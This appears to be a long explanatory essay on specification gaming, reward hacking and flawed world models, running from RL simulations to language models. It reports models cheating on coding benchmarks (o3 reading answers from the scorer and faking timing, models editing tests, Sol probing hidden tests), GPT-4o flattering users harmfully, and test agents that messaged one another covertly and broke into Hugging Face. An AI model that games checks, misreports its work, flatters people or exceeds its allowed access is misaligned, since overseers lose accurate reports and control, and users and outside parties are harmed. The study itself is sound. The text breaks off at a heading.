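In all these cases, as in the boat race, testing replaced prediction. Testing works when trials use few resources and failures don't matter, and it works much better for short loopholes than for long ones. Suppose an agent has four possible moves, and a loophole gives reward only if the agent makes the right ten in a row. An agent moving at random would need about a million tries on average, or 17 minutes in a simulator that runs 1,000 tries a second. If the loophole needed twenty moves, the search would take about 35 years in the same simulator.

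Training can find longer exploits if the earlier stages are useful by themselves. When Baker and colleagues trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over walls. Later they learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, jump on top of the box and "surf" on it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground. A plan to take control from people would be much harder to learn in stages, since people would probably respond to the first stage. These cases are therefore good evidence that gaming needs no world model, but they give little reason to think that an agent without one could cause a catastrophe.

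Some loopholes depend on the agent's lack of understanding. Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before. It stopped exploring and stayed in the starting town near water and flowers whose animation kept producing slightly different screens. Whidden solved the problem by requiring a bigger difference between screens. Dharna and colleagues point out that the loophole wouldn't have worked if the agent had registered only that flowers were present, although the agent might then have found another source of novelty.

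### Bigger networks and better sensors

Anecdotes can't establish whether gaming gets worse as agents improve, because nobody records the weaker agents that missed the loophole. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) were among the first to study this systematically, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, then measured the true reward they earned. The table gives their results for networks of increasing size, whose parameter counts varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

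| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
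| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The clearest example is the average-speed proxy, where the agent controls a car joining a motorway. Agents with smaller networks merge and slow the other cars slightly, while those with larger networks stop on the slip road to keep the motorway traffic moving. Suppose all ten cars would drive at 10 metres a second if the agent merged, and the other nine would drive at 12 if it stopped. Stopping would raise the average speed from 10 to 10.8, but the agent's car would never arrive.

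Pan and colleagues also varied three other capabilities. In Riverraid, longer training first improved the true reward and then reduced it, even though this proxy had caused no trouble as networks grew. When they gave the agent in the traffic simulation finer control over its acceleration, the true reward fell while the proxy score stayed about the same.

The remaining experiment comes closest to varying how much information the agent has. The agent in the COVID simulation sees test results but not the true number of infections, and each day it tightens, loosens or keeps the social-distancing rules. Its proxy reward counts infections and the severity of the rules, while the true reward also includes political cost. Pan and colleagues increased the rate of random testing, which gave the agent a more accurate picture of the epidemic. The proxy reward did not clearly change, and the true reward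 fell slightly.

A possible explanation is that better data lets the agent tighten the rules before the public sees much illness. Larger networks did this in the same simulation, and Pan and colleagues counted such early restrictions as politically damaging. But the result is weak evidence that knowledge makes gaming worse, because it comes from one proxy in one simulation, the effect is small, and an agent using the information to exploit the proxy should have scored higher on it. More testing also improves the agent's knowledge of current infections, but not of how its actions, such as a lockdown, would affect them.

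### Sudden drops in true reward

The four sudden changes are the most worrying part of the study. In each, once the network passed a certain size, the proxy score rose quickly and the true reward fell sharply because the agent had switched to a different kind of behaviour. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen no sign of this. A high correlation between the proxy and the true reward did not prevent such failures either. The two were positively correlated in nearly all the cases that Pan and colleagues checked, the main exception being the car on the slip road.

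They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing them with a trusted one. Each of their detectors did little better than chance on at least one task.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation for such sudden changes. If we plot each policy as a point according to how often it takes each action in each state, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and some corner always has the highest proxy score. As the proxy moves away from the true reward, the highest-scoring corner stays the same for a while, then switches to another that may be far away. This shows how a smooth change in the set-up can produce an abrupt change in behaviour, though it doesn't fully explain Pan and colleagues' results, because they changed the agent and not the proxy.

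Karwowski and colleagues also measured how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They randomly generated small environments and pairs of reward functions, a true reward and a proxy, then gradually increased how hard the agent optimised the proxy. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of their experiments, and typically rose throughout in the others. They calculated the agents' policies from the environment's actual transition probabilities, so the agents had perfect world models. So in most cases, a perfect world model and a flawed proxy were not enough to cause a decline, although real proxies may go wrong more or less often than random ones. The decline was milder when agents gave most weight to immediate rewards.

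Later work has found similar patterns in much larger systems. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that language models began to cheat on a set of coding tasks only above a certain scale. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), reinforcement learning that trains models to reason makes them game their tasks substantially more often.

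### An agent that practised in its own simulator

None of these studies gave the agent a separate model of the world that could be wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) did in *World Models*, training an agent entirely inside a simulator that a neural network had learned. In the task, taken from a research version of the shooting game Doom, monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100.

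One network compressed each frame of the game into a short list of numbers. A second network, trained on 10,000 games of random play, predicted the next list and whether the agent was about to die. A tiny controller with 1,088 parameters was then trained inside this simulation instead of the game itself.

In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting, or put out fireballs as they formed. Neither is possible in the real game. The movements led to situations unlike any in the random play, and the network's predictions there were wrong. The controller also had access to the network's internal state, which made errors easier to find.

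Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the simulator less predictable. The network gives probabilities for what happens next, and a setting called temperature controls how random each draw from them is. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one on 100 games.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
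| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

An agent that moves at random survives for 210 steps on average in the real game. With the simulator's temperature set to 0.10, the controller had an almost perfect score in the simulator but did no better than the random agent in the real game. The agent's search for errors in the simulator doesn't fully explain this result, because at such a low temperature the simulated monsters never shot, whatever the agent did, so it had nothing to learn from. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulator was harder than the real game, where the controller comfortably passed the 750 steps that count as solving the task.

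The last column shows the model gap described earlier. The proxy gap is close to zero because the researchers wanted the agent to survive, so this is model exploitation, not specification gaming. The remedy would help an agent with a bad objective just as much as one with a good objective, and the same is true of correcting the greenhouse controller's belief about the heater.

The remedy also shows that a world model's usefulness depends on more than its accuracy. The extra randomness gave the network no new information about Doom, but it made plans that relied on one precise error less dependable, while dodging fireballs still worked. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes related results by Lambert and colleagues from 2020. In a simulated running task, the correlation between a model's fit to the data and the resulting agent's reward was as low as 0.07. The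 researchers could also alter a model so that it fitted the data equally well but the agent earned half as much reward.

### Robots trained on imagined video

Training inside a learned simulator has become popular in robotics because practice on real robots is slow and can be dangerous. The simulator is now usually a large network that generates video of the predicted results of a robot's movements. The robot's own network produces the movements from camera images and a written instruction.

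Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, describe much the same problem as in Doom. The simulator may show the robot picking up an object when the real gripper would miss, and training then reinforces a movement that would fail. Small errors build up because the simulator generates new video partly from its own earlier output, which *HaWMPO* (2026) describes as a continuing difficulty with long simulations. Errors also increase as the robot improves, because it starts doing things that were not in the simulator's training data. Jiang and colleagues therefore start some practice runs just before the critical moment, so that the simulator has less to predict, and retrain the simulator on the improved robot's attempts.

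Jiang and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, WMPO, on the standard LIBERO tasks, giving both the same number of recorded attempts to learn from. A robot that had seen a single demonstration of each task started with a success rate of 40.5 percent. This rose to 50.9 percent with WMPO and 69.5 percent with the new method. On the longest tasks, WMPO brought no improvement, while the new method raised success from 13.8 to 35.8 percent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that WMPO's simulator was too unreliable for long tasks. This is plausible, but the methods also differ in how the robot practises, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a better simulator.

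In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that video simulators often show success when the robot has narrowly failed. They added near misses to the training data and made the simulator predict whether each attempt succeeded. These predictions were correct about 87 percent of the time. Training in this simulator improved success on two real tasks by 23.4 and 13.3 percentage points. When the researchers retrained the simulator on the new attempts and repeated the process, success rose by another 13.3 points on average.

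In both studies, the reward is meant to represent exactly what the designers want, such as a cup in the right place. The false successes come from errors in the simulator, and correcting those errors makes the robot more useful. The results don't show what happens to people's interests when the reward is wrong.

*Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) applies flawed rewards to the video simulator itself. The researchers rewarded the simulator with two general-purpose scoring systems, and it learned to produce videos that scored well even though the robot in them had failed at the task. Specification gaming can therefore cause errors in a world model. A robot that later practised in such a simulator could fail because of the simulator's flawed training objective.

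### Varying only the accuracy of the model

These experiments don't settle whether the perfect-world-model assumption matters. In most of them, the agent could practise its loophole many times, so the results show little about what an agent could do by foresight. Capability and predictive accuracy also tend to improve together. A larger network may find better policies, predict their results better, or both, and an experiment that changes only the network's size can't separate these effects.

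Pan and colleagues changed the agent while keeping flawed proxies fixed, and Ha and Schmidhuber changed the simulator but used a sound reward. A direct test would keep a flawed proxy fixed and change only the accuracy of the world model. No such study seems to have been published, although one may exist. Liu and colleagues come fairly close, since they improve the simulator between rounds of training, but their simulator also predicts the reward, so the reward changes too.

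The motorway simulation would be convenient for this experiment. A planning program would use a copy of the simulator to choose a policy for the joining car, then carry it out in the original without any practice there. The researchers would introduce errors of different sizes into the copy, while keeping the proxy, the available actions, the number of policies compared and the planning horizon the same. At each level of error, they would measure both gaps by recording the program's predicted score, its actual score and everyone's commuting time.

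They would also need a second program with the correct objective, because a bad world model makes any planner perform worse. To see why, suppose merging is worth 10 on both the proxy and the true objective, while stopping the car is worth 12 on the proxy and −20 on the true objective. Suppose also that each program's estimate of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error.

| Typical size of error (standard deviation) | Chance that the program with the flawed proxy stops the car | Its average true reward | Average true reward with the correct objective |
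|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −20 | 10 |
| 2 | 76% | −12.8 | 10 |
| 10 | 56% | −6.7 | 9.5 |

Larger errors reduce the harm from the flawed proxy, but only because they make the choice more random. Even when the typical error is five times the difference between the two proxy scores, the program stops the car slightly more than half the time. If there were many other plans, large errors would more often lead it to pick one that was useless for any purpose.

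The effect of a systematic error would depend on what the copy got wrong. If the copy left out that other drivers slow down for a merging car, stopping would bring no benefit in the copy and the program would always merge, however accurate the copy was otherwise. An error about the length of the road, however, might not affect the choice. This fits the theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which concerns how a model ranks policies. The experiment would therefore have to vary the kind of error as well as its size.

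Keeping the proxy fixed is also difficult. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) points out that a flawed model can predict situations that never occur in reality, such as two cars in the same place. A reward function that is correct for every real situation can still assign any value to an impossible one. In the paper's experiments, planning with a flawed model sometimes failed completely even with such a reward function. To avoid confusing these failures with gaming, the researchers could allow only model errors that keep the simulated traffic physically possible.

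The motorway experiment would still only test a plan that takes one simple decision and meets no resistance. Drivers in the simulation don't notice that the car has stopped on purpose, and nobody tries to take control of it. A harder version could add a supervisor who intervenes when the car behaves oddly, so that the program has to predict the supervisor's response as well as the traffic. If much smaller errors in the world model were then enough to stop the gaming, this would be evidence that gaming against opposition requires a more accurate model than gaming without it.

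## Experiments on language models

Unlike a program that steers a simulated car, a large language model has learned from vast amounts of text and can usually infer what the person who set a task wanted. Even so, researchers in 2025 and 2026 found leading models gaming their tasks. Other researchers found that a model can predict well even when its internal representation of what it is predicting is badly wrong.

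### Cheating on programming tasks

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives them programming and AI-research tasks with automatic scoring. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. OpenAI's model o3 wrote code that took the correct answer from the scoring program, which had already calculated it, and interfered with the timing so that the code seemed to take almost no time. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7 percent of its runs on a broad set of tasks called HCAST. It did so more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI-research tasks, including in every run of one task.

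o3 did this despite knowing what the user wanted. After it had produced its plan for the graphics-chip task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time, though on some other tasks it reliably answered that its behaviour was fine. On another task, adding instructions such as not to cheat made almost no difference. Even when the prompt said the work would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to game the task in 14 of 20 runs. METR thinks the model may still have recognised the scenario as contrived. But METR knew of only one case of similar gaming by the people it had paid to do the same tasks, even though they earned more for higher scores.

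o3 got nothing for a high score in these tests. METR's explanation is that the model learned to cheat during training, when high scores did earn reward, and carried the habit over to tasks that look similar.

METR had to judge from transcripts whether a model was cheating, which is sometimes ambiguous. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by making honest success impossible. They altered the tests for programming tasks from two existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. One task is to count certain whole numbers between 10 and 20. The right answer is 2, but the altered test accepts only 3. The researchers told the models to prioritize the instructions and not to change the tests, so any model that passed had cheated.

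The tests had two altered versions, one with a single expected answer changed and one with an added test that contradicted an existing one. The table shows how much the results for OpenAI's GPT-5 varied.

| Tasks | Altered tests | Instructions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems | One wrong answer | Strict | 2.9% |
| Short problems | Contradictory pair | Loose | 92% |
| Short problems | Contradictory pair | Strict | 1% |
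| Large software projects | One wrong answer | Strict | 76% |
| Large software projects | Contradictory pair | Loose | 66% |
| Large software projects | Contradictory pair | Strict | 54% |
| Large software projects | Contradictory pair | Strict, with an option to stop and ask for a human | 9% |

The strict instructions were to stop and explain if the model found a faulty test. With them, GPT-5 almost never cheated on short problems, but o3 still cheated on 33 percent of them. An explicit alternative to cheating helped both models on the large projects but helped Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 much less. METR's instructions not to cheat offered no such alternative, which may partly explain why they failed.

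These are all programming tasks, but five of the eight settings in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* involve no programming. In one, a customer-service agent is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its performance, and the researchers checked whether it left the link out more often for angry customers. In another, the model has to summarise some articles, but one of the files is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program that would check its work, saw that it checked only the format, and invented the missing summary. Every leading model tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most of the eight settings.

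### One model, three time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, gaming made this measure almost useless for OpenAI's new model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating for this model than for any other public model it had tested with its standard software for running agents.

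| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and the highest at nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is unfair to a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it never did. Discarding the cheating runs left no data at all for several of the longest tasks. From other benchmark scores and the general trend, METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of its competitors. (OpenAI had the right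 to review METR's post, but METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.)

An agent can start without the information it needs to cheat and look for it. On a task with hidden tests, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the tests contained, much as Cohen and colleagues' agent would try putting the card in front of the camera.

### Good predictions from a bad map

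A language model has no separate simulator that researchers can compare with reality, so they have to infer its world model from its behaviour, most obviously from its predictions. But good predictions are weaker evidence of an accurate world model than they seem. For example, a town might let drivers turn left, turn right or go straight on at 95 percent of its junctions, and block one of the three at the rest. A program with no map that chose among the three at random would make a legal move more than 98 percent of the time.

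Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, devised a more demanding test with two parts. A model with a correct map should allow the same continuations after two routes that end at the same junction, and different continuations after two routes that end at junctions with different options. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) describes the two requirements as merging histories that lead to the same state and separating histories with different possible futures.

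Models that gave good directions for taxi rides had incoherent maps, and they became unreliable when there were detours. A model can often continue a familiar route correctly because it has seen similar sequences before, but it can handle a detour only if it knows how the streets connect.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues gave a model trained on planetary orbits a small amount of new information and examined how it extrapolated, since this should reveal what it assumes about the world. The model predicted the planets' paths very accurately, but the law of force its answers implied was nonsense. Such a model could forecast a planet's next position and still be no help in predicting what would happen if someone moved the planet. An agent planning an unfamiliar action has to make the second kind of prediction.

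Researchers disagree about how well models trained on board games represent the game internally. Some used probes, simple programs that try to read the board position from the model's internal activity, and concluded that the model keeps track of the game. Others found only a fragmented representation. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes can wrongly suggest a sound world model, and instead searches for sequences that make the model's output depart from the true rules.

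These results don't automatically apply to the systems that METR tested. The taxi and planet models learned from one narrow kind of data, and the first test applies only to worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A frontier model was trained on text about maps and gravity, and it can often look things up or run a calculation. Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on the frontier models of 2026. The evidence that their world models are flawed is less direct and comes mainly from the mistakes they make while working.

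### What a model has to know to cheat

Some of those mistakes occur while the model is cheating. In one METR task, agents had to build a system for solving programming-contest problems. In many runs, the agent assumed that the answers were stored somewhere accessible and wrote code to read them, but no answers were there. METR counted this as reward hacking because it thought training had probably taught the model to look for answers. It is also model exploitation, since the agent chose a plan that could work only if its false assumption were true. Many of o3's other attempts failed too.

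The successful attempts relied on accurate knowledge of a small part of the environment. To fake the summary, Claude needed to understand only one short program, which it had just read. Gaming was much more common on RE-Bench than on HCAST. METR suggests this was partly because the model could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, although the tasks also differed in difficulty and in the software around the model.

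Zhong and colleagues varied this knowledge directly. When the models could read the altered tests but not change them, many still found ways to pass. When the researchers hid the tests, successful cheating fell to nearly zero. Only the models' information about the flawed tests differed between the two conditions, which is quite close to the experiment that the motorway simulation would allow. Hiding the tests also made the models worse at honest work on the original tasks, as in the invented numbers for that experiment.

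The comparison is limited because a model that can't see the tests doesn't know that they contradict the instructions, so it may have no reason to cheat, and because Zhong and colleagues measured successful cheating, not attempts. Sol's behaviour also suggests that hiding information works less well against an agent that can probe for it. Still, these results fit an agent whose general world model may be full of errors but that can examine the part of the world that determines its score. This is unusually easy in programming, because the scorer is code that the model can read and often run. A model planning to seize power would have no equivalent code to show it how a government would respond.

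### Ability and inclination

A stronger model might game more because it finds more loopholes, or less because its developers have trained it not to use them. Suppose a weak model finds a loophole in 20 percent of tasks and uses it in 90 percent of those cases. It games 18 percent of all tasks. If a stronger model finds a loophole in 90 percent of tasks and uses it in only 30 percent of those cases, it games 27 percent of all tasks, even though it is much less likely to use a loophole it finds.

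Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on the large software projects, but the newer and more capable Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* reports the same pattern in a smaller set of scenarios. In those, o3 gamed by far the most, and both the newer Claude Opus 4 and the older Claude 3.5 gamed less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Capability alone does not determine the rate, since it rose and then fell across successive Claude models.

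*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* makes a more controlled comparison, using four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers built the second model from the first, using reinforcement learning to teach it reasoning. The second model gamed more in every pair, by between 32 and 170 percent in relative terms. Gaming rates roughly quadrupled on average on programming tasks and rose by 43 percent on the others. Programming exercises made up much of the training, so the models may have learned to game such tasks during it.

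Even this comparison doesn't fully separate ability from inclination. The researchers chose exploits that take little skill, but some of the models without reasoning training struggled with the data-entry task and never got far enough to cheat. The models with reasoning training also wrote more often that a made-up answer would score well. They may think about this more, or just write down more of what they think.

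Giving a model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more at a high reasoning setting than at a low one, though for half of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model had at least one task where more reasoning reduced its gaming. Grok 4 had the highest overall rate, and the two Claude models had the lowest. One of them, Sonnet 3.7, did much worse in the other two studies, so a model's rank evidently depends on which opportunities to game it is given.

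The effect of instructions is the clearest evidence that inclination matters. GPT-5 was equally able to cheat under both sets of instructions, but its cheating rate on the short problems fell from 92 percent under the loose instructions to 1 percent under the strict ones.

More capable models may also game differently. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of gaming that they expect models to move through as they become more capable. A model first exaggerates surface features that raters like, such as length. It then fabricates reasoning to support an answer, then exploits weaknesses in its human or automated judges, and finally tampers with the tests, records or tools around it. Each level generally requires more understanding than the one before. But the order isn't fixed, since the StarCraft agents changed who controlled their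 army without understanding what they were doing. The survey draws on many different systems rather than following a single series of models up the levels.

On the large projects with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues found that OpenAI's models cheated in more varied ways than Claude did. GPT-5 and o3 made considerable use of four methods: editing the tests, redefining what "equal" means, giving a different answer the second time a test calls the code, and writing special code for a particular test. Claude mostly edited the tests, which is easier to prevent and to spot. The language models that the researchers used to look for cheating caught 86 to 89 percent of it on the short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the large projects.

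### Random errors and consistent ones

All of these studies count how often models misbehave, whereas arguments for catastrophe usually involve an agent that pursues a wrong goal consistently over many steps. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models err this consistently or fail differently each time. Most of the research took place in an Anthropic fellowship programme, and the models date from the summer of 2025.

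They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its behaviour changes between attempts at the same task. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Three greenhouse controllers illustrate the difference. Each alternates between two temperatures. The owner again wants 20 °C, and the loss is the square of the deviation from that temperature.

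| Temperatures | Bias² | Variance | Owner's average loss | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 °C and 23 °C | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 17 °C and 23 °C | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 20 °C and 26 °C | 9 | 9 | 18 | 50% |

Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models at least 30 times on each question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, programming, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They adapted the formula to each type of answer.

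Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The researchers call this their most robust finding. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question were more incoherent than those with less, though about equally accurate. However, giving the models a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence slightly in most cases.

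As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but stayed as incoherent or became more so on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. According to the researchers, this suggests that models learn the right target sooner than they learn to move towards it reliably.

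They concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Objections to the study

In his post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. It is a ratio, so a model that almost never errs can have an incoherence near 100 percent, and a rock is perfectly coherent because it does the same thing every time. He also argued that in most of the experiments, errors became more consistent or stayed equally consistent as models got larger. And the small models on the bowl-shaped surface had a large bias because they couldn't do the task, so their bias is no evidence of what they would do if they could.

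The ratio gives odd results for gaming. Suppose a model cheats with probability *p* on each attempt at a task, and the right behaviour is never to cheat. If cheating is scored as 1 and honesty as 0, the squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. A model that cheats once in a hundred attempts is 99 percent incoherent, and one that always cheats, like o3 on the RE-Bench task, is 0 percent incoherent. The first model would get the same score whether it cheated at random or for a very good reason.

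One of the researchers agreed with some of the criticism, saying that "coherence" was a confusing word for whether errors are consistent across samples, which is what they had measured, and that some of their writing had overstated what the results implied for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein, the senior author, defended the general approach. He expects measured trends in different kinds of error to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do, and he would much prefer a system whose remaining errors were mostly random.

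A reader of RobertM's post gave perhaps the best argument for the study's relevance. A very capable AI with the wrong objective would know which action served that objective and would take it every time, so inconsistent errors are some evidence that an AI isn't of this kind. The evidence is weak, partly because an AI hiding its aims would behave well whenever it thought it was being tested. Another reader pointed out that good poker players vary their play on purpose, so inconsistency can also be deliberate.

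*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions themselves could explain the finding about longer reasoning. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can make any of them seem plausible. Answers reached by long arguments would then vary more, whatever model was answering.

Hägele and colleagues themselves raise the limitation that matters most for specification gaming. They divide bias into two gaps, one between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and one between that objective and what the designers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks. Where it isn't, they worry that it would come to dominate, because greater capability reduces the variance and the first gap but not the second. Their summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog therefore recommends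 worrying relatively more about reward hacking.

An agent can also be badly wrong about the world without its behavior showing much variance. If it has a fixed false belief, it makes the same mistake every time, like the delivery robot that always chose the afternoon, and this counts as bias. So even if the study is right about current models, it mainly concerns agents that act erratically.

### If imperfect agents are erratic

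Erratic behaviour would make a long harmful plan less likely to succeed. If a plan has 100 essential steps and the agent has a 1 percent chance of ruining the plan at each step, the agent completes it 37 percent of the time. If the chance is 5 percent, the agent completes it 0.6 percent of the time.

But the errors that would derail a harmful plan also ruin useful work. An agent that completes half of its useful 100-step tasks may be making fatal errors at only about 0.7 percent of steps. At that rate, it would also complete half of its harmful 100-step plans if the steps were equally difficult and nobody opposed it. Developers want their models to finish longer tasks, so they have a strong incentive to reduce these errors, which would also weaken the protection against harmful plans.

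Some ways of reducing variance leave a wrong objective unchanged. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from the same model reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and had no effect on bias. If the third greenhouse controller averaged nine independent settings each night, its variance would fall from 9 to 1 and the owner's loss from 18 to 10, but the greenhouse would still be 3 degrees too warm on average. Averaging is rarely possible for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't undo one attempt and try again. Developers may find other ways to make agents more reliable, however.

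A single random error can do serious harm without any plan if it is irreversible. But random errors are less likely to add up to a catastrophe, because different copies of a system make them at different times. Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI each control part of an electricity grid, and each sets its safety limits too loosely 1 percent of the time. If the errors are random, about 100 parts of the grid are at risk at any moment, and the rest of the grid can help cover for them. But if the copies share an objective that rewards looser limits, all 10,000 parts may be at risk at once.

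## Incidents involving real systems

Since 2025, AI companies have published detailed accounts of incidents in which their models gave users harmful replies or broke into other organisations' computers. An over-agreeable version of ChatGPT needed hardly any beliefs about the world to give harmful replies. The agents in the 2026 break-ins knew a great deal about computers but were badly wrong about their own situation.

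### An over-agreeable ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and it wrote some.

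OpenAI had trained the model to write replies that scored well on a weighted mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

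An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval makes up 20 percent of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. Now suppose two changes each add 10 percentage points to approval's share. With either change alone, the honest reply still wins by 7.1 to 6.9, but with both, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8, so testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

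OpenAI's account doesn't mention or require a false belief on the model's part, unlike Xu and colleagues' theory of sycophancy. The model didn't need a long-range plan either. OpenAI admitted in its first explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A short horizon would discourage Cohen and colleagues' agent from trying the card in front of the camera, but it doesn't help when the flawed reward is immediate approval.

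OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured it specifically. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

The tests that OpenAI did run gave good results, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, so the trial shared a flaw with the training. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update. The problem was clear by the Sunday after the release, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began withdrawing the update the next day. According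 to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, though this figure indicates how many people the update could have reached, not how many it hurt.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of it. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report about the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gives a separate account based on six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

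The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. According to the instructions, an agent that used any other method would fail. But some tasks were impossible because the specified weakness could not lead to the flag. The test's creators put the share of impossible tasks at 30 to 40 percent. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

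OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them apart. But about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages, and roughly 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face. Most were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5 percent were GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93 percent were among the 198 that no model had solved. On these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one, so agents that called their tasks impossible were probably right in most cases.

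### A check that nobody ran

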